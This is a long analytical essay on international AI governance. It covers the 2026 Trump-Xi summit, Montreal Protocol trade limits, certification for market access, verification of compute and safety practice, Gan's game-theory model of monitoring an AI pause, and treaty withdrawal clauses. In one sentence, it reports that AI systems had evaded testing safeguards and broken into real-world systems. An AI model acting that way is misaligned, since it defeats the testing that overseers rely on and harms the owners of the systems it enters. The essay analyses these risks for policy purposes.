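The best-known results of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November were only spoken. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". Because neither government has defined these guardrails, they can't reassure a developer about what its rivals will do.

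The next day Bessent gave CNBC two versions of an agreement on military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. In the first, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that picks a single truck to destroy would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower but clearer agreement in November 2024, when the White House published their statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

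In its own account of the Shenzhen meeting, China's foreign ministry said Xi called for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The ministry did not describe any specific safety mechanism. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records one formal step, an agreement to draw up an action plan for stable relations in general.

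Presidents Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The consultant George Chen thinks both sides may prefer to start with something easier than AI and chips, such as farm trade, and build trust from there (quoted in Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### Why governments want different agreements

The United States opposes global AI rules partly to protect the technology's benefits. Trump accepts that AI has harmful elements that need careful management, but warns that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His administration also sees America's lead in AI as protection, with Bessent telling CNBC that it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

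A country that hosts most of the leading companies can regulate them itself. As Chatham House points out, this leaves it with no incentive to constrain them through a treaty. It can act faster on its own, without giving a vote to countries that have no frontier developers. The argument is less persuasive because the United States isn't using that power. Its September accord with six companies has no penalties, and BigGo Finance quotes Trump as saying in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation to control the technology.

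China argues that all countries should have a say in how AI is governed. When Premier Li Qiang proposed a new AI organisation in July 2025, he warned that a few countries and companies might keep the technology for themselves. A year later, 29 countries signed the treaty establishing the organisation in Shanghai, where it will be based. They included Brazil, Russia and Serbia, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General attended the signing.

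A seat in Shanghai appeals to African governments that don't belong to the G7, the OECD or the network of AI institutes. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi has also argued for shared rules and technical standards, and told Trump in September that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. But China may accept common standards more readily than outside checks on whether its developers meet them. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept verification that would give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. The treaty is unlikely to relieve much competitive pressure by itself, since none of the other members that Reuters named has a developer near the frontier.

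The governments outside both camps argue that they will suffer the consequences of other countries' decisions. Their leaders make their case in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which refers to AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. The leaders want companies to carry out mandatory tests before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

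*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how quickly the group formed. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's Mark Carney to ask him to join, and Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Carney has proposed a global body for "technology stability".

These governments also depend on the companies they want to control. In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, Finland's foreign minister advised European countries to know where their computing power comes from, who controls it and what happens if they lose it. She distinguished this from the race to build frontier AI. A country that doesn't know what would happen if it lost its computing power will hesitate to ban an American model. In June 2026, Chatham House thought this kind of anxiety had made middle powers less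 willing to adopt strict rules. The September call suggests that a few alarming incidents can restore some of that willingness, though signing a call is much easier than giving up a model.

### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

Governments that wanted to protect the ozone layer in 1987 faced a similar problem with outsiders. If rich countries stopped making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), factories elsewhere could make them instead.

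The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol dealt with this in two ways. First, the treaty would take effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals, so no country had to go first with only a few small partners. Second, members had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. They later also banned imports from non-members of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

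Each new member made it more costly to stay outside. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and air-conditioned cars, joined in 1992. A country outside the agreement could apply for an exemption from the trade limits if it could prove it was following the rules. Developing countries got ten extra years and a fund that helped pay for new equipment. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The trade limits only partly explain this, because companies were also developing substitutes and the fund made joining cheaper.

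Advanced chips are the closest equivalent for AI, since few factories can make them and officials can count them. But the United States already withholds the best ones from China to protect its own lead. On 16 November it tightened the limits again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to Bessent, Nvidia's second-tier H200 is still the most advanced chip China can buy under licence.

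China cannot get those limits lifted by making its developers more careful. A country that joined the Montreal Protocol escaped the trade ban, but a Chinese company that tested every model for six months would still be unable to buy Nvidia's best chips. To copy the protocol, the United States would have to offer China chips in exchange for safety practices, which would sacrifice part of the lead it is trying to protect. China may also be losing interest in such an offer. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own chips, although he thinks they are probably many years behind.

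A clause that keeps an agreement from taking effect until enough countries have joined would be easier to copy. For example, governments could agree that a testing rule takes effect only once the countries that have joined host two-thirds of the computing power used to train frontier models. This would reassure developers in the first countries to sign. But the United States hosts so much of that computing power that it could probably block the agreement by staying out.

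A ban on outsiders' AI products would be harder to enforce than a ban on their refrigerators, because anyone with an internet connection can download an open model without going through customs. The Montreal Protocol's members faced a similar problem with goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. They decided in 1993 that banning these goods was not feasible. A car part designed with an untested AI model would be just as hard to recognise.

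### Certified safety practice as the price of market access

Governments can also make market access depend on what a developer does rather than on what its home country has signed. A developer could then sell in member countries only if an approved certifier had confirmed its safety practice. American developers could qualify even if the United States did not join. This would be a deliberate version of the Brussels effect, based on access to several countries' markets.

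Suppose a developer earns $30 billion a year, 20 per cent of it in member countries, and keeps 40 cents of each dollar as profit. Leaving those countries would cost it $2.4 billion a year in profit. It would stay if meeting their requirements cost $1 billion a year, but leave if it cost $3 billion. If more countries joined and the members' share of its revenue rose to 50 per cent, leaving would cost $6 billion a year, and the developer would accept the $3 billion requirements. A small coalition can therefore enforce modest requirements, but it needs to account for more of the developer's revenue to enforce demanding ones.

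Aviation regulators have used market access to change a foreign government's practices. In January 2014 the US Federal Aviation Administration lowered India's safety rating because the country's oversight of its airlines did not meet international standards. Indian airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. India hired more safety inspectors and regained the higher rating in April 2015. Restricting access may be harder with AI, because a person in Oslo can use a model that runs in Texas, whereas an aircraft has to land in a country to pick up passengers there.

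The threat to exclude a developer also has to be credible. If a hospital's records system depends on one model, the government won't want to ban that model over a missing certificate. The threat is more credible when buyers have alternatives. If Anthropic and OpenAI were certified and Google were not, the hospital could switch, and Google would have a good reason to get certified. Competition, which encourages developers to cut tests, would then encourage them to restore some.

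Governments would have to apply the same requirements to their own companies, or other countries could challenge the scheme as disguised protectionism. Even a fair scheme might lead the United States to threaten tariffs, as it did after the European Union fined Google. A group of countries would be harder to punish than one, which is a reason to build the coalition before enforcing the requirements.

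Certifiers would also need skilled people and a lot of computing power. Chatham House puts the European Union's budget for implementing and enforcing the AI Act at €1 billion, and cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies will invest $527 billion in 2026.

Open models are difficult to cover because there may be no seller to exclude. Member countries could still require hospitals, banks and cloud companies to use only certified models. This would protect many ordinary users, but it would not stop a criminal from running an uncertified model at home.

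Developers could also keep their most dangerous models out of the scheme by using them only inside the company. If a developer sells a certified model to the public but uses a stronger, untested one for its own research, customers in member countries can't see the stronger model or refuse to buy it. Governments could close this gap by certifying the whole company instead of each product. The certifier would then need access to the company's offices and computers, and to models it may prefer to keep secret.

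## Verification, enforcement and exit

Governments can hide what they are doing from each other, just as a developer can hide its strongest model from a certifier. Suppose the United States and China would each prefer that both slow down rather than both race. They may race anyway, because neither can see what the other is doing and each fears being the only one to slow down. A promise alone won't reassure them, but they might be reassured by verification, in which others check that a party is doing what it agreed to do.

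### Detecting a breach, proving it and answering it in time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reports that an American assessment of the START nuclear treaty distinguished between collecting information, judging how much a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time.

Exposing one violation of an agreement can make the next harder to detect. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) mentions this dilemma. Suppose a country has promised not to train bigger models, and a satellite photographs large cooling units behind one of its warehouses. The country says it stores frozen fish there. To prove a breach, its rival needs an inspection or a source inside the building. If the proof comes from a tapped phone line, publishing it reveals which line the country should stop using.

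Proof of a breach may also come too late to undo it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that nobody can yet verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Ordinary training already creates many copies, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A country that admits a breach and promises to delete the model may therefore keep what it gained.

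### What outsiders can check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed overview of the options. It covers AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for months. Inspectors have to check both that a country's declared computing is what the country says it is and that there is no large undeclared computing elsewhere. The paper proposes six layers of verification, each meant to work even if the others fail. The table's entries on secrecy are rough judgements.

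| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Risk to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of their own activity | Some features exist, but serious security problems remain | High if someone breaks the chip's security |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | Needs development; the strongest versions need new hardware | High, unless both sides trust the device |
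| Sensors outside the chip | Meters record signals such as power use, and inspectors rerun some declared work | Needs development and computers that both sides trust | Low for the meters, higher for the reruns |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Ready | Moderate |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready | Moderate |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications | Already in use | High, and without the other side's consent |

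The first three layers could reveal the most, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that the secure processing built into current chips is better suited to checking a single chip than a full frontier training run. Sensors are at a similar stage. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) caught nearly all the hidden training in a test, but the test used only one chip running a small model. The three layers that rely on people are available now, but it is unclear how well they work. For example, a secret project with twenty loyal employees might never produce a whistleblower.

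Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most of the verification methods they review need years of research, but that giving inspectors physical access can often take their place. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with a slow connection to the outside could still run a model for users, but it could not efficiently join thousands of others in training one.

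Inspectors can also check whether a data centre's records account for enough of its computing capacity to rule out a forbidden training run. Suppose a hypothetical data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its records account for 7 million of them, and inspectors confirm a sample by rerunning the work. If a forbidden training run needs 5 million chip-hours, the remaining 200,000 are too few for one. The method fails if the same developer has spare hours in many other data centres.

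Undeclared chips are harder to monitor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and a separate effort that looked only for large facilities located about 15 per cent of the chips. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

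New chips are much easier to track than hidden existing ones because so few factories make them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect searches for hidden chips to fail first as developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. This is a good argument for registering chips now, even if governments have not agreed on what the register is for.

### Safety practice and limits to development

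Checking safety practices places fewer demands on a country than checking a limit on development. If developers promise to test each model for six weeks before releasing it, an inspector can ask to see the test records, interview the testers and repeat some of the tests. The developer has an incentive to help because it wants credit for the work. The inspector must still confirm that the developer tested the same model it released. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a secure environment that confirms which model is in use without revealing its weights, although current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.

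Published test results alone are weak evidence, since a company can leave out the bad ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors see confidential records and examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use. It describes four levels of assurance, the first of which matches the best current practice. At the second, which it recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more and rely less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. The audits in the White House Accord would therefore have to rely partly on the companies' honesty, even if the auditors are independent.

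That may be tolerable when inspecting a company whose staff would report a fake test, but it is much less tolerable when inspecting a government that orders its staff to deceive inspectors.

To verify a limit on AI development, inspectors have to establish that no prohibited work is happening anywhere in the country. This is even harder if the limit covers research as well as large training runs, because research leaves fewer signs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers trying to advance the frontier eventually need more chips and become easier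 to notice.

Scher lists 28 measures that might help, several with precedents. American nuclear plants have had full-time resident inspectors since 1978, and AI companies could have them too. A whistleblower programme could copy the US securities regulator's, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but none has ever done so, which suggests governments may hesitate to use a strong inspection right even when they have one.

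Probably thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI research, so inspectors could keep track of many of them. This would work less well once AI systems do most of the research, because a secret project could then run copies of a model instead of recruiting researchers whose colleagues would notice they had left.

### Gan's agreement clock

Gan models a pause between two countries, one six months ahead of the other. For 36 months, both stop trying to build more capable AI but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. This is longer than the original six-month lag because the follower makes most of its early progress by copying the leader, and it has less left to copy as the gap closes. The leader therefore has 12 months to discover the violation and restart its own development.

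Meanwhile, both countries keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7. The leader still has the same visible advantage but less than half as long to respond.

To find out when the agreement fails, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats and its rival doesn't respond, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. If the leader catches the cheating in time, it resumes development and both race. Compared with a joint pause, cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if it works and loses it 1.5 if it fails. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32 per cent (0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5)).

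Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would discover an ongoing violation, and *w* the number of months in which a discovery is still useful. The chance of discovering the cheating in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so deterrence requires

*m* × *w* ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 0.383

Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*. A country gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, so it will not pay more than that:

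27 × *m* ≤ 1.5

Neither country will therefore pay for monitoring that yields more than about 0.056 discoveries a month. At that level, the leader needs at least 6.89 months to respond, and the follower's catch-up time falls below this at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth to either country.

| Case | Shortest catch-up time that allows cooperation | Cooperation holds until |
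|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 5.4 months | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.9 months | Month 10.9 |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, so each country is less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds for as long as the model applies. After month 31.8, the pause is due to end before a cheating country could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the leader would need 13.8 months to respond but has only 12, even at the start.

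More evenly matched countries have less time before the follower catches up. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, and copies nothing, catches up in 4.4 months. In that case, cooperation never begins at the normal monitoring cost, though it could at half that cost.

These dates depend on invented payoffs, and Gan acknowledges that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. The model also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm and that the follower always has 12 months to catch the leader cheating. If the follower's time shrinks as well, cooperation may end at month 12.4. Even when deterrence works in the model, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time. Both countries racing also remains a possible outcome throughout.

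The most doubtful assumption is that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the start passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it to do something important, such as disabling the leader's data centres.

The threat to restart the race may also not be credible. When Gan replaces the mild risks in the payoffs with those of the scenario, where a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader at first prefers to let the follower cheat. Cooperation becomes possible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and it ends at month 10.4.

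Even if the model's exact dates are wrong, monitoring that is fast enough on the first day of a pause may be too slow two years later if both sides keep building data centres. Negotiators could require faster detection each year. They could also limit new chips, which in this model would stop the time available for detection from shrinking.

### When inspection is itself a danger

Gan measures the burden of monitoring by the resources it uses, but governments may care more about what inspectors learn. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why arms control is rare, because a state could let inspectors in. But inspectors looking for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the base they are inspecting. An agreement must require enough openness to reassure one side without making the other vulnerable, and sometimes no level of openness does both.

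In their starkest case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could presume a country guilty if it refuses to cooperate. Such a rule would discourage stalling, but it would have wrongly presumed that Iraq's programmes were still running.

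Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The powers still limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. During the Cold War, too, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

AI agreements look hard to verify. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies and found that arms control almost always failed when a technology had many uses and was hard to tell apart from its civilian versions. They expect AI to fall into this "dead zone". To find out whether a model is used to plan deliveries or air strikes, an inspector might have to examine its inner workings, and could learn a lot about the army or company that uses it. They suggest regulating what countries do with such technologies instead of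 what they possess, but admit that other countries could then respond only after the damage was done. This approach would suit a ban on certain cyberattacks much better than a limit on training dangerous models.

One reply is that chips and data centres are easier to inspect than software. Coe and Vaynman themselves think that a ban on producing nuclear material would be easier to verify than a ban on turning it into bombs, because production takes place in a few large facilities. Frontier training runs also need large facilities, at least for now. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. That preparation includes finishing the development of inspection methods that protect secrets, such as a device that reports only whether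 a data centre kept to the rules.

Another reply is that the stakes could outweigh the risk. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that general AI arms control is unlikely to succeed but argues that control of superintelligence could work even if inspections expose more than states would like. A government that expects a race to end in disaster might reasonably accept some spying to avoid it. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, such as after a change of leader, can also lead states that expected deception to take a chance on intensive verification.

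The secrecy argument seems strongest against limits that cover military data centres. It is much weaker against tests of models that companies already sell to the public, because the developers have fewer secrets to lose and already share some with auditors.

### Who could impose a cost

A government can fine a company under its own laws, but as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out, no outside power can force a state to obey an arms control agreement. States rely mostly on reciprocity, meaning that if one builds a banned weapon, the others will too.

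Abandoning an AI pause is a poor punishment for a small breach of it. If China trained one forbidden model and the United States responded by resuming all the development it had paused, both would be back in the race they had wanted to avoid. China might therefore expect the United States to overlook the breach. The threat of a milder response, such as extra inspections or a temporary cut in chip supplies, would be more credible.

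Other countries could impose sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto sanctions at the UN Security Council. Barnett mentions military force as a last resort, but acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to commit to it. Some proposals would give each member a key to the others' AI data centres, which it could withhold to stop them from operating. This would work quickly, but it would also let a government shut down a rival's hospitals and banks in an unrelated dispute. The treaty evidence in favour of enforcement concerns milder penalties, such as financial sanctions.

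### Leaving an agreement

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a limit on the computing power used in training should end. None of the earlier treaties the paper covers specifies when its purpose has been met. They mostly set out how a member can leave.

States have used withdrawal clauses in several treaties. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed the decision before the notice period ended, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003. Many members still do not recognise that withdrawal. The United States has twice given notice that it was leaving the Paris climate agreement. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a successor to the START treaty, before it expired, rather than withdrawing.

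An exit clause makes an agreement easier to join, since a government doesn't have to commit its security to a deal that may not suit conditions in ten years. But it also gives members a reason to keep engineers and chips ready in case another member leaves. Open withdrawal is still less dangerous than cheating, because a rival learns of it immediately and both can restart the restricted work on the same day, while monitoring might take months to detect cheating.

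Finke proposes a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it.

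The fixed term is easy to verify, but developers who expect it to end could spend the fifth year preparing to race. The four-month period is based on the risk that a country outside the agreement will catch up, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Members need some way to respond to such a country, but a general right to withdraw over extraordinary events would also let a member leave simply because it had changed its mind. Negotiators could narrow this right by allowing withdrawal only when an outsider has acquired a stated amount of computing power.

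Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Under the general law of treaties, a member could then usually leave only with everyone's consent. Finke points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which kept its members in for about 14 years before they could leave. But some members broke its limits without leaving, so an AI agreement would need good inspections even more if it had no withdrawal clause.
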